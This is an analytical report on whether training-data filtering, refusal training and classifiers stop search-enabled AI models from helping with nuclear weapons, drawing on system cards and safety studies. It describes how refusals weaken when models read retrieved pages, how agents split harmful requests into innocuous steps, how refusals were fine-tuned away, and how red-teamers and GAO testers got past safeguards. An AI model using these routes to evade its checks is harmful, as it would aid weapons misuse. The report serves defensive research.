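Judging documents is harder, because two old reports may give different values for the same quantity. A specialist might know that a later paper corrected one of them, or that one laboratory's method was unreliable. A model without that literature could take the value it found first. Some declassified reports also have passages blacked out, and a reader needs some knowledge of the subject to guess how much is missing.

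Filtering may still hinder a model most when the model has to combine documents. Technical authors leave out what they expect readers to know. A laboratory report written for close colleagues might use undefined symbols, or an approximation that only holds under certain conditions. The explanation may be in other documents that the filter removed. The model could look those up too, but only after noticing that something is missing.

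Similar gaps slowed the Livermore physicists but did not stop them from completing a design on paper. Experts calculated the results of their imaginary tests for them, and a model with a search engine would not have that help. But a model can read through a library much faster than three people can.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the filter's weakness against search might not matter much, because a person could use the search tool directly. This argument is less convincing when the task is to read fifty documents and notice that two of them conflict.

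Neither the open-book test nor ordinary benchmarks measure any of this missing background. Bogen and colleagues criticise tests based on WMDP for leaving no room for open-ended reasoning about information that a user brings in. A better experiment would give a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model the same search tool and the same long task. Any difference in their performance would show what the filter still achieves when the model can look up the documents.

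### Biology questions with and without a browser

OpenAI has tested models on the live web, which is closer to real use than supplying an abstract. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers deep research, a ChatGPT feature that used an early version of OpenAI's o3 model to run many searches and write a long report on the results. OpenAI lists removing sensitive CBRN material from training data among the safeguards for this family of models, so deep research was, at least nominally, a filtered model with a search tool. OpenAI also reported tests on nuclear questions, but its most informative comparisons of performance with and without browsing are in biology and cybersecurity.

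OpenAI tested its models on 350 questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, about why virology experiments had gone wrong. The answers were not online, but OpenAI found that browsing still improved performance because the model came across useful information, though never the solutions. With browsing, the released model scored 55%, and a research version without the final safety training scored 62%. The research version was 21 points ahead of GPT-4o, but that lead came from a better model as well as from browsing.

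Browsing helped less on the other biology tests:

| Test | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 68% | 72% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 27% | 28% |
| WMDP biology questions | 87% | 90% |

The small gain in the top row isn't surprising. The questions were meant to be obscure to anyone who hadn't worked in the field or tried the procedure, so a web search would often find nothing useful.

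The model scored 87% on WMDP without looking anything up, despite the CBRN filter. The filter either did not target the knowledge those questions test or missed much of it. Because the model could already answer most of the questions, browsing could add little. A model with a more effective filter would start from a lower score and could gain much more from browsing. The small gains in the table are therefore weak evidence that browsing does little to help a filtered model.

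### When the search finds the solution

OpenAI tested the model on more than 100 public capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The results appear at first to show a large gain from browsing, though people had posted solutions to many of the challenges. The table gives the share of challenges the model solved with twelve attempts at each, and its success rate per attempt.

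| Level | Twelve attempts, no browsing | Twelve attempts, browsing | Single attempt, browsing | Single attempt, browsing, excluding those that found hints or solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

With twelve attempts, browsing raised the college-level score by 36 points. But when OpenAI checked what the model had read, it found many attempts in which the model had come across crucial steps or the hidden text itself in someone's account of the same challenge. After the researchers excluded these attempts, the success rates with and without browsing were within the margin of error of each other. Excluding them may be slightly too harsh, because some would have succeeded without the hint, but most of the apparent gain seems to have come from looking up answers.

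OpenAI treats this as contamination, a flaw in the test that makes the model look more skilled than it is. That is reasonable for predicting how the model would do against a new target, since nobody has posted a solution for one. But someone trying to repeat what a weapons laboratory did in the 1950s could sensibly start by looking up how others solved parts of the problem. An estimate of the risk from public nuclear documents should therefore include much of the gain that OpenAI subtracted.

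An account of a hacking challenge may contain the whole solution, while detailed weapon designs remain secret, so the comparison isn't exact. The public nuclear literature probably provides less of the answer than those accounts do, but more than the useful background the model found for its virology questions.

### A filtered open-weight model with a web browser

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous a determined group with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing harmful requests, and then to use a web browser while working on biology problems. They kept the resulting model private.

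OpenAI had applied its CBRN filter and had also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. The experiment therefore covers much of the scenario in which someone downloads a filtered model, removes its refusals and connects it to the web.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge and scored lower on the three other biology tests OpenAI ran. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already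 available to the public, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. These models date from 2025, so newer ones would give different absolute results.

Most of the improvement in biology came from the model having a browser and no longer refusing requests. This fits the argument that reading documents can make up for what a filter has removed, but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI's filtering may have removed very little.

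Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved in the same way. They trained both models not to refuse, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. The gpt-oss model card doesn't compare gpt-oss with an unfiltered version of itself, and this is the closest available substitute, though not a very close one, since the two models may differ in many other ways. Still, the result suggests that halving the biology data made little difference. That is plausible, because a model can often learn a fact from the half that remains, especially if several documents repeat it.

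It is therefore hard to tell whether the browser restored missing knowledge or the model had most of it all along. Training gpt-oss on the documents the filter removed, and giving it the browser as well, could help answer this. Wallace and colleagues say they did not try this, but they think it could increase the model's abilities further, because many harmful capabilities depend more on combining a lot of knowledge than on reasoning. If a model with the browser improved after training on the removed documents, that would be evidence that search had not fully made up for the filter. The comparison would need a control model given the same amount of extra training on other text, since any additional training might help.

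Even with the browser and targeted training, the model did worse than human experts at working out what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures. For one test, biologists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used that weren't available online, then introduced errors. Filtering and searching have little direct effect on knowledge that nobody has written down. Nuclear weapons work also depends on such knowledge, including how to machine difficult materials, although a model might infer some of what an experienced worker knows from related documents.

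In cybersecurity, the browser barely helped. Wallace and colleagues had blocked the sites that carried published solutions because these had caused a problem earlier. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped in only 4%. Most failures came from poor general working habits, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach.

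The biology questions were often about published facts and procedures, while the hacking exercises mostly required the model to work through a problem step by step. Designing a nuclear weapon would involve both kinds of work. A search tool can restore published measurements that a filter removed. It would help much less with long calculations, but the filter would leave most of the model's ability to do them in place.

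## How search access changes what a model refuses

A search tool can give a filtered model some of the knowledge it lacks, but the model may still refuse to use that knowledge for a harmful request. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning them on examples of such requests paired with refusals. Wallace and colleagues removed these refusals from gpt-oss to measure what it could do. Other researchers have left the refusals in place and measured whether models still refuse when they are given text to read.

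Models often refuse less when they have search access. The size of the drop depends heavily on the model, and the largest drops were in open-weight models that are now fairly old.

### Refusals with and without documents

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models without tools, with a Wikipedia search tool, and with web search tools. Four were open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Another AI model judged the responses. The table gives average refusal rates across the five models, with a range where the two web tools gave different results.

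| Harmful requests | No search | Wikipedia | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 unsafe prompts | 97% | 80% | 78–83% |
| 250 harmful tasks for web agents | 84% | 63% | 60–61% |

On these requests, nearly all of the decline in safety came with access to Wikipedia, and the rest of the web added little, although Yu and colleagues describe safety as declining with broader access. In a further test on a small Llama model, retrieving a single document caused most of the drop, and more documents or more accurate searches made little difference. Instructions to consider safety before searching and again before answering usually raised the refusal rate, but rarely to its level without search. Refusal rates fell less in larger models. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and the smallest version both refused nearly all of the unsafe prompts without Wikipedia, but with it they refused 94%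 and 68% respectively.

A model that stops refusing a request doesn't necessarily give a dangerous answer. When the models could search Wikipedia, their average score on the unsafe prompts fell only from 4.9 to 4.5, on a five-point scale where 5 means free of harmful content. Many of the requests they stopped refusing probably got vague or cautious replies.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), at Bloomberg, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software automatically finds relevant passages and puts them in the model's context. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, they counted the unsafe answers that eleven models from 2023 and 2024 gave to 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five passages from Wikipedia.

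Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe. Unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 3.6% to about 13% for GPT-4o, but only from 0.3% to about 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemma-7B also seemed unaffected, but because it was poor at using documents. It refused 22% of a set of harmless questions even though the passages contained the answers.

### Harmless pages and stored knowledge

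An and colleagues checked whether the models were copying harmful material from Wikipedia and found that only 5.3% of the sets of passages contained an unsafe answer to the question. When the passages were safe, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. Some models used harmless information for harmful ends, such as drawing on a document about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. Models also added their own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents.

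In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) examined this more closely using real web pages. They took 320 harmful requests from a public test set and collected up to five relevant pages for each, 1,405 in all. The pages ranged from warnings or arguments against the request to exactly what it asked for. Eight open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fetched the pages and responded. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

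| What the model read | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| An unrelated page | 1.72 |
| A relevant page opposing the request | 2.25 |
| A relevant page providing what the request asked for | 2.91 |

Even the pages with warnings raised the score by an average of 25%, or a little under half a point. The rise in points is easier to interpret, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. A full refusal scores 1, and if it scored 0 instead, the same rise would be 56%. The 25% figure also does not mean that the models complied with 25% more requests.

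In one case, a page telling fire wardens how to respond to a bomb threat led a model to write a threat. The page contained no threat, so the model must have supplied the content itself. Nawal and colleagues looked closely at two models and found that nearly nine-tenths of the three-word sequences in such responses did not appear on the page. The responses were usually closer to what the same model wrote with its refusals disabled than to the page. When the researchers replaced a page's words about the harmful subject with neutral ones but kept the warnings, most of the model's tendency to refuse returned. A relevant page seems to get the model writing about the subject, and the model then fills in the details from its training.

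If this explanation is right, data filtering should help, because a page can't draw out knowledge that the model never learned. Consistent with this, responses from the larger of the two models after reading a warning page averaged 4.15 for requests that it could already answer from memory and 2.25 for requests that it couldn't. A page warning about nuclear proliferation would probably have little effect on a model that knew nothing about weapon design. A page with technical content is more of a problem, because the open-book test showed that filtered models can use what they read.

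### Long tasks made of harmless-looking steps

Deep research agents, such as the one in ChatGPT, plan a project before they search. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 313 harmful requests to QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Qwen. (This is a different team from the Chen, Tucker and colleagues who built Anthropic's filter.) The model answered 7% of the requests on its own and 49% as part of an open-source agent called WebThinker, counting any response without typical refusal phrases as an answer.

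An agent differs from a plain model in several ways, so the researchers added the differences one at a time. Here an AI judge decided whether the model had refused.

| Set-up | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 7% |
| With a research role | 16% |
| With a role and web access | 19% |
| With a role, web access and long examples | 23% |
| Full agent | 42% |

Web access accounts for only three points of the increase. When the researchers removed search from the full agent, it answered about as many requests as before, but its reports scored lower on a measure of harmful detail.

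The biggest jump came from running the whole process. The agent's software divides a request into jobs such as planning, browsing and editing, and gives them to the model in turn. A request to build something dangerous may become an instruction to summarise a page about a material. Chen's team trained two simple classifiers on the model's activations, one to detect signs of refusal and the other to detect harmful content. The content looked neutral while the model was browsing. By the time the model was writing the report, the content looked clearly harmful, but the signs of refusal did not return and the model was treating the request as a writing job.

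This account is plausible, though some individual steps may be harmless. A model given only one of them has little reason to refuse, so the software may need to show it the whole task.

Nawal and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. Harm scores averaged 2.66 when a model fetched a page while answering a harmful request, and 2.44 when it had fetched the same page one turn earlier, before it saw the request. They suggest that a model that has started acting on a request is less likely to stop. Yu and colleagues similarly suspect that instructions to retrieve and answer crowd out the safety instructions.

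The deep research figures are rough, but the increase is probably too large to be a measurement error. For an agent built on another Qwen model, counting refusal phrases gave a compliance rate of 87%, while the AI judge gave 32%. The judge's figure for QwQ-32B alone is 7% in one part of the paper and 0% in another.

Chen's team also did red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 complied with 10% of plain requests, and the more successful of two attacks raised this to 51%. An and colleagues found that attacks developed against a model without documents mostly failed once it had documents to read. A developer therefore has to test the model with the tools it will have in use, since testing the model alone could miss some weaknesses and find others that don't matter.

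### How much depends on the model

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (September 2026) tried to separate the effects that earlier studies had mixed together. They used an AI model to help write harmful questions that Wikipedia articles could answer, then put 346 of them to five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested each model with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with related documents that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. The table shows how often the models gave the requested information.

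| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 26% | 75% | 9% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 41% | 4% | 0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26% | 91% | 19% | 1% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10% | 41% | 13% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16% | 83% | 17% | 2% |

Documents with the answer had a large effect on every model. When three automated judges rated the responses for harm instead of accuracy, related documents without the answer made Qwen's responses clearly more harmful and Phi's slightly more harmful, while the other three models stayed near or below their usual rates.

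Indira Saravanan and Fraser also distinguished refusals on principle from replies that the documents did not contain the answer. The researchers had told the models to use only the documents, so replies that the answer was missing became more common with related documents and even more common with random ones. A model that declines for this reason looks safe in a test but might answer if a better search found the right page.

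Their results are closer to those of Nawal and colleagues than they first appear. Both teams tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, and both found that relevant pages without the harmful answer clearly affected only the Qwen model. The 25% average combines a 37% increase for four Qwen models with a 12% increase for four others. QwQ-32B, the main model in the deep research study, is also from Qwen.

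The evidence that harmless pages weaken refusals is therefore good for Qwen's models and mixed for others. An and colleagues found the effect in Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the Llama model that showed little of it in later tests. But they counted a passage as unsafe only if two AI judges agreed that it contained an unsafe answer, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded related documents that even partly answered the question. Some of the Bloomberg passages counted as safe may therefore have given part of the answer.

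The rates in *RAG-Safety-Bench* are also uncertain because its three automated judges agreed only moderately, with agreement scores between 0.47 and 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall trends were similar with each judge, so comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than any single rate.

There is much less evidence about commercial models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested none, because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. Nawal and colleagues ran a smaller check on several, leaving out copyright requests. They found that warning pages raised the harm score by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. On chemical and biological requests, the nearest category to nuclear weapons, the scores of o4-mini and Claude did not change.

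Nearly all of the models in these five studies date from 2023 to 2025. The newest model tested both alone and as a full agent is GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced. It refused every request when tested alone but answered 10% as an agent, a much smaller change than for QwQ-32B. Current models may well do better still, but these studies can't confirm it.

### Nuclear requests and refusal training

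None of the five studies reports a category for nuclear weapons. The 450 requests from Yu and colleagues cover subjects such as fraud, violence and cybercrime, and the sixteen risk categories in the Bloomberg study don't mention nuclear weapons. The 320 requests from Nawal and colleagues include 42 on chemical and biological subjects. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of their requests were on nuclear subjects. *RAG-Safety-Bench* comes closest, with seven questions on radiological weapons. A refusal quoted in the paper shows that at least one question concerned fallout from nuclear weapons.

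Radiological questions had some of the largest increases in harmful answers when the document contained the answer, but seven questions are too few to conclude much from. Developers may also train models harder to refuse requests about nuclear weapons than about fraud, in which case the average results would overstate the problem for nuclear weapons.

For public nuclear documents, the large effect of pages that contain the answer probably matters more than the disputed effect of harmless pages. A user who asks a search-enabled model about a declassified technical report may be giving it such a page. The questions in *RAG-Safety-Bench* were also openly harmful, which should have made them easier to refuse. Someone searching nuclear literature for weapons information could ask what a symbol means or why two reports disagree. A historian might ask the same questions, and refusal training can't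 reliably tell the two users apart when they do.

Changes to training could make refusals more reliable. An and colleagues recommend safety training designed for models that read documents, since current training mostly uses requests without documents. Developers could also add long research tasks to that training. Filtering might help too, but none of the five studies compared the refusals of a filtered model with those of an otherwise identical unfiltered one, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

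Refusal training alone is a weak safeguard for an open-weight model, because people who download it can train the refusals away. When a developer hosts the model on its own servers, refusal training should still stop many openly harmful requests. But a model that refuses 97% of those requests without search may refuse noticeably fewer with search, which is a good reason to add classifiers outside the model.

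## Safeguards on searches, retrieved documents and answers

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can place classifiers at several points between a question and its answer. If a user asks a search-enabled model why two declassified reports from the 1950s give different values for the same quantity, the provider can check the message, the model's search query, the sites it tries to open, the pages it retrieves, and the draft answer. The provider can also review the account later. The user might be a historian or might want the correct value for a weapon, and each check covers only part of the evidence that would help distinguish the two.

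### The message and the search query

Checking the user's message takes little computation because the model hasn't fetched or written anything yet. The check works best when the user states a harmful purpose, which the user asking about the two reports doesn't do. The message also doesn't include the reports' contents unless the user has attached them.

A check on the search tool alone misses any report that a user pastes into the chat or uploads. The provider can close this gap by running the same classifier on pasted text and uploaded files as on web pages.

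A search query can be more revealing than the user's message, because the model may turn a vague question into a precise query with technical terms the user didn't know. But queries are short, and many of their words are also used in reactor engineering or history. A long research task can involve dozens of queries that look harmless one at a time. Blocking one query may achieve little, because a model whose search fails will often try different wording.

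OpenAI built checks at several of these points into ChatGPT agent, a product that browses websites and runs code for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a system that scans user messages, calls to external tools, and final answers. A fast classifier flags content about biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether that content is dangerous and whether the user may see it. The system should cover search queries, since they are tool calls. OpenAI doesn't list retrieved pages among the things it scans, though dangerous content from a page could still trigger the check on the answer.

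| Stage | Task | Target content caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier | Tell biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Tell dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The second row comes from deliberately difficult examples, including some that an earlier version had missed, so the reasoning model probably does better on ordinary conversations. OpenAI chose to catch more dangerous content and accept more false alarms. Misses add up across the stages, because content that the fast classifier misses never reaches the reasoning model. If both rates held for the same material and the errors were unrelated, the system would catch 0.96 × 0.838, or about 80%, of the difficult cases.

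### Blocking and permitting sites

OpenAI also blocks ChatGPT agent from visiting certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activity, but doesn't name them. This kind of blocklist works well for a site that exists for a harmful purpose, such as a market for stolen card details.

Public nuclear literature is mostly on the websites of governments, universities and publishers, alongside many harmless pages. Blocking those sites would cut off historians, reactor engineers and many people with unrelated questions. A provider could block individual pages instead, but it would have to keep a list of the public documents that matter most, much like the redacted Livermore bibliography. Users could work out some of the entries, because a page that opens in a browser but never for the model is probably on the list. Blocking a page may also fail to block its contents, since the same report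 may be on several sites and a book or paper may quote the passage that matters.

A stricter provider could permit only approved sites. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it placed a similar limit on the tool in which the agent runs code. The tool could download only images and certain datasets, such as widely used official government ones. OpenAI did this to stop malicious web pages from causing the agent to leak a user's data. A provider that approved sites for being trustworthy would probably include the government archives and university libraries that hold much of the declassified record. Keeping nuclear documents out would require a much shorter list, which would leave a general search tool of little use.

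### The retrieved page

A classifier can check the text of a retrieved page before the model can use it. Because the check doesn't depend on the page's address, it can catch a copy on an unfamiliar site. If the classifier wrongly withholds a reactor textbook, the provider can correct the mistake without retraining the model, whereas a textbook filtered out of the pretraining data stays missing until the next training run. The classifier could also remove a passage and keep the rest of the page, as token filtering does with training documents.

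But a classifier that reads only the page can't distinguish a historian from a weapon designer, so it has to withhold the page from both or neither. It can do somewhat better if it also reads the conversation, but it may still miss information that is spread over several documents. Each of the two 1950s reports might pass on its own, and the user might care only about why they disagree. Checking pages also doesn't cover what a model adds from its own knowledge, which can matter because even harmless pages sometimes make a model less likely to refuse.

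Errors add up when a model reads many pages. Suppose a classifier wrongly withholds 0.1% of harmless pages. For a task that involves 50 pages, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

The real figure for a nuclear historian could be much higher, because most of the pages would be close to the subject the classifier looks for. If the software removes pages silently, the user may also get an incomplete answer without realising it.

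### The draft answer

A check on the draft answer covers everything the model would tell the user, however the model obtained it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with deep research agents, harmful content was easier to recognise in the agents' final reports than during browsing. That is a good reason to put a strong check on the answer, even if there are earlier checks.

Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it, so a check on the finished answer comes too late. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the display while a separate check decides whether to block the answer. OpenAI uses this for higher-risk cases and runs a two-stage scan on all conversations.

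When a classifier detects a restricted biology task or a harmful output from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's software blocks the request and passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate many legitimate users. It later rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In tests, the retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer requests to Opus 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

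This approach makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's skill. It would help less with a public nuclear document, because a weaker model can read it too, as the open-book test showed. The weaker model's answer would need its own check.

Stricter safeguards usually block more harmless requests too. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for Sol, but allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. Ordinary users would probably have a smaller share of their harmless requests refused, because most of their questions are unrelated to dangerous biology.

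An answer check is less reliable when a user splits a request into parts. Explaining one symbol in an old report is harmless by itself, but explaining many of them may not be. The check can cover the whole conversation, but it may not have access to the same person's earlier conversations.

### How well the combined checks have held up

Some of the best evidence on the combined checks comes from attempts to defeat them. Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave it to 16 testers with relevant PhDs and asked them to obtain dangerous biological information. All their conversations used tools such as web browsing. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each of these, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided on review that the content was allowed.

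The UK's AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many different requests, using inside information that ordinary users wouldn't have. OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three more ways to get past some layers of the safeguards, but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so a failure in that monitoring could undermine the rest of the system. But it thought reading the reasoning was better than reading only the answer, because the reasoning can show what the model has inferred about the user's purpose.

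These tests mostly show that the safeguards had weaknesses and that OpenAI fixed the ones people found. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that each chatbot produced a feasible attack plan within 12 hours after the testers got around its safeguards. The plans involved explosives or attacks on the power grid, and none was nuclear.

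### Reviewing the account later

Reviewing a user's account history can reveal connections between questions that looked harmless separately. OpenAI expects someone developing a biological weapon to need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so it is less worried about one dangerous answer getting through and relies on a combination of refusals, blocks and bans to slow the person down. The same reasoning should apply to a nuclear weapons project, which would presumably involve even more steps.

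When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for automated and sometimes human review. OpenAI can then impose stricter blocking, restrict some abilities, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or close the account.

Review can come too late, after the user already has the information. It can also miss someone who uses several accounts or asks only a few questions. Business accounts are also a problem because thousands of people may reach the model through one of them. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier to each person's requests so that it can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

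### Which of these safeguards cover nuclear weapons

Most of these published safeguards were designed for biology. In OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra, the first stage of the misuse scan looks only for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so the subject of nuclear weapons would not by itself send a question to the second stage. The model's training and OpenAI's general usage policies might still block the question.

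OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places nuclear and radiological risks in a research category, for areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the company's criteria for full tracking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, lists nuclear risks among those the company assesses. These commitments don't mean that OpenAI runs a classifier on retrieved pages to detect weapons information.

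Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of subjects with additional safeguards, which does not rule out others. Companies also leave out details that might help attackers, so the lack of a published nuclear safeguard is only weak evidence that none exists. Anthropic has, however, described one nuclear classifier in some detail.

### Building a classifier around nuclear secrets

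In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information from Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a top secret computing environment. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading commercial model in such an environment.

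After a year of this testing, the two organisations started work on a classifier. The NNSA couldn't share everything it knew about what worrying questions looked like, and Anthropic needed to protect the privacy of its users' real conversations. The NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish possible weapons development from harmless discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to see it, and Anthropic's staff turned it into a classifier.

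Anthropic tested the classifier on invented conversations. It generated harmful and benign prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent the results back. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

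This is a sensible way to use classified expertise without disclosing classified information. But if some of the best indicators are classified, the list can't include them, and the classifier may miss questions that would alarm an NNSA expert for reasons Anthropic isn't allowed to know.

### What the test scores show

In 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It labelled the remaining 5.2% of the harmful prompts as benign, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*.

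Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts were benign, but the percentages imply a rough number. All the mistakes were missed harmful prompts. Those mistakes made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so the harmful share of the test was

3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 73%

With 300 prompts, that means about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 11, and about 80 benign ones.

Nearly three-quarters of the test examples were harmful, a far larger share than in real traffic, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how the classifier would perform in use. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 27% accurate on this test, but 99.999% accurate on real traffic if ten in a million conversations were harmful.

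The way Anthropic wrote the prompts is another reason for caution. One classifier that Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tested for their training-data filter did very well on model-written documents but badly on real ones. The nuclear prompts began with examples from government experts, so they may be more realistic. But Anthropic improved the classifier by repeatedly testing it on prompts of this kind, and it doesn't say whether the final scores came from a fresh set.

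### When concerning conversations are rare

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Suppose, with assumed figures, that 10 of every million conversations are concerning, and that the classifier catches 94.8% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

real cases flagged = 10 × 0.948 ≈ 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of flags that are real = 9.5 / 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

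Someone reading the flagged conversations would go through about a hundred harmless ones for each concerning one. Reducing the false alarms would help far more than catching the last few per cent of real cases:

| Benign conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms per million | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% |

Anthropic's test was too small to show which row is closest to the truth. The classifier flagged none of about 80 benign prompts, but a classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of such prompts would still have a 5% chance of that result. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a false flag.

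The actual number of false alarms could still be well below 1,000 per million conversations, because the benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects and most conversations are not. If one conversation in a thousand concerned a harmless nuclear subject, and the classifier wrongly flagged 3.6% of those and no other harmless conversations, there would be about 36 false alarms per million. About one flag in five would then be correct.

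That calculation depends on how many people are discussing nuclear subjects, which can change within days. During a crisis in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then used a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to correctly identify them as harmless.

A second review of this kind can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. In the example with 1,000 false alarms, if the second tool dismissed 95% of them and kept 95% of the real cases, about 50 false alarms and 9 real cases would remain, few enough for people to read. The second tool would dismiss far fewer false alarms if it made the same mistakes as the first, for example by relying on the same alarming words.

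The harm from false alarms also depends on how the provider responds to a flag. If it only withholds an answer, 1,000 mistakes in a million conversations might be an acceptable nuisance. Closing accounts or contacting the police on the same evidence would be much worse, because more than 99% of the people affected would be innocent.

Someone working on a weapon would probably have many conversations, so the classifier may be more likely to catch them than its 5.2% miss rate suggests. If misses were random, the chance of missing three conversations in a row would be about 0.01%. But misses probably aren't random, because someone whose questions sound like reactor engineering in one conversation may ask similar questions in the others, and the classifier could miss the whole project.

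Anthropic says the classifier has worked well on real conversations, but it gives no rates. In its example of a success, the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic staff who were testing Claude and didn't know the classifier was running. This was a fairer test than one the staff had prepared for, although such prompts are probably easier to catch than a careful user's questions. At that stage, the classifier was still experimental and monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic, so many conversations didn't pass through it.

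### Who can judge a nuclear conversation

The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies lack the experience and expertise to classify nuclear secrets or manage their misuse. Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote it, researches the safety of AI and nuclear systems. The report is mainly about companies that want sensitive nuclear data to help license reactors or do defence work, but its objection also applies to a company that must decide whether a conversation about a reactor is really about a weapon.

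The partnership with the NNSA partly addressed this problem, because government experts chose the indicators and checked the labels. Anthropic presents this division of labour as a strength and has offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Sharing it could considerably help smaller companies without nuclear experts.

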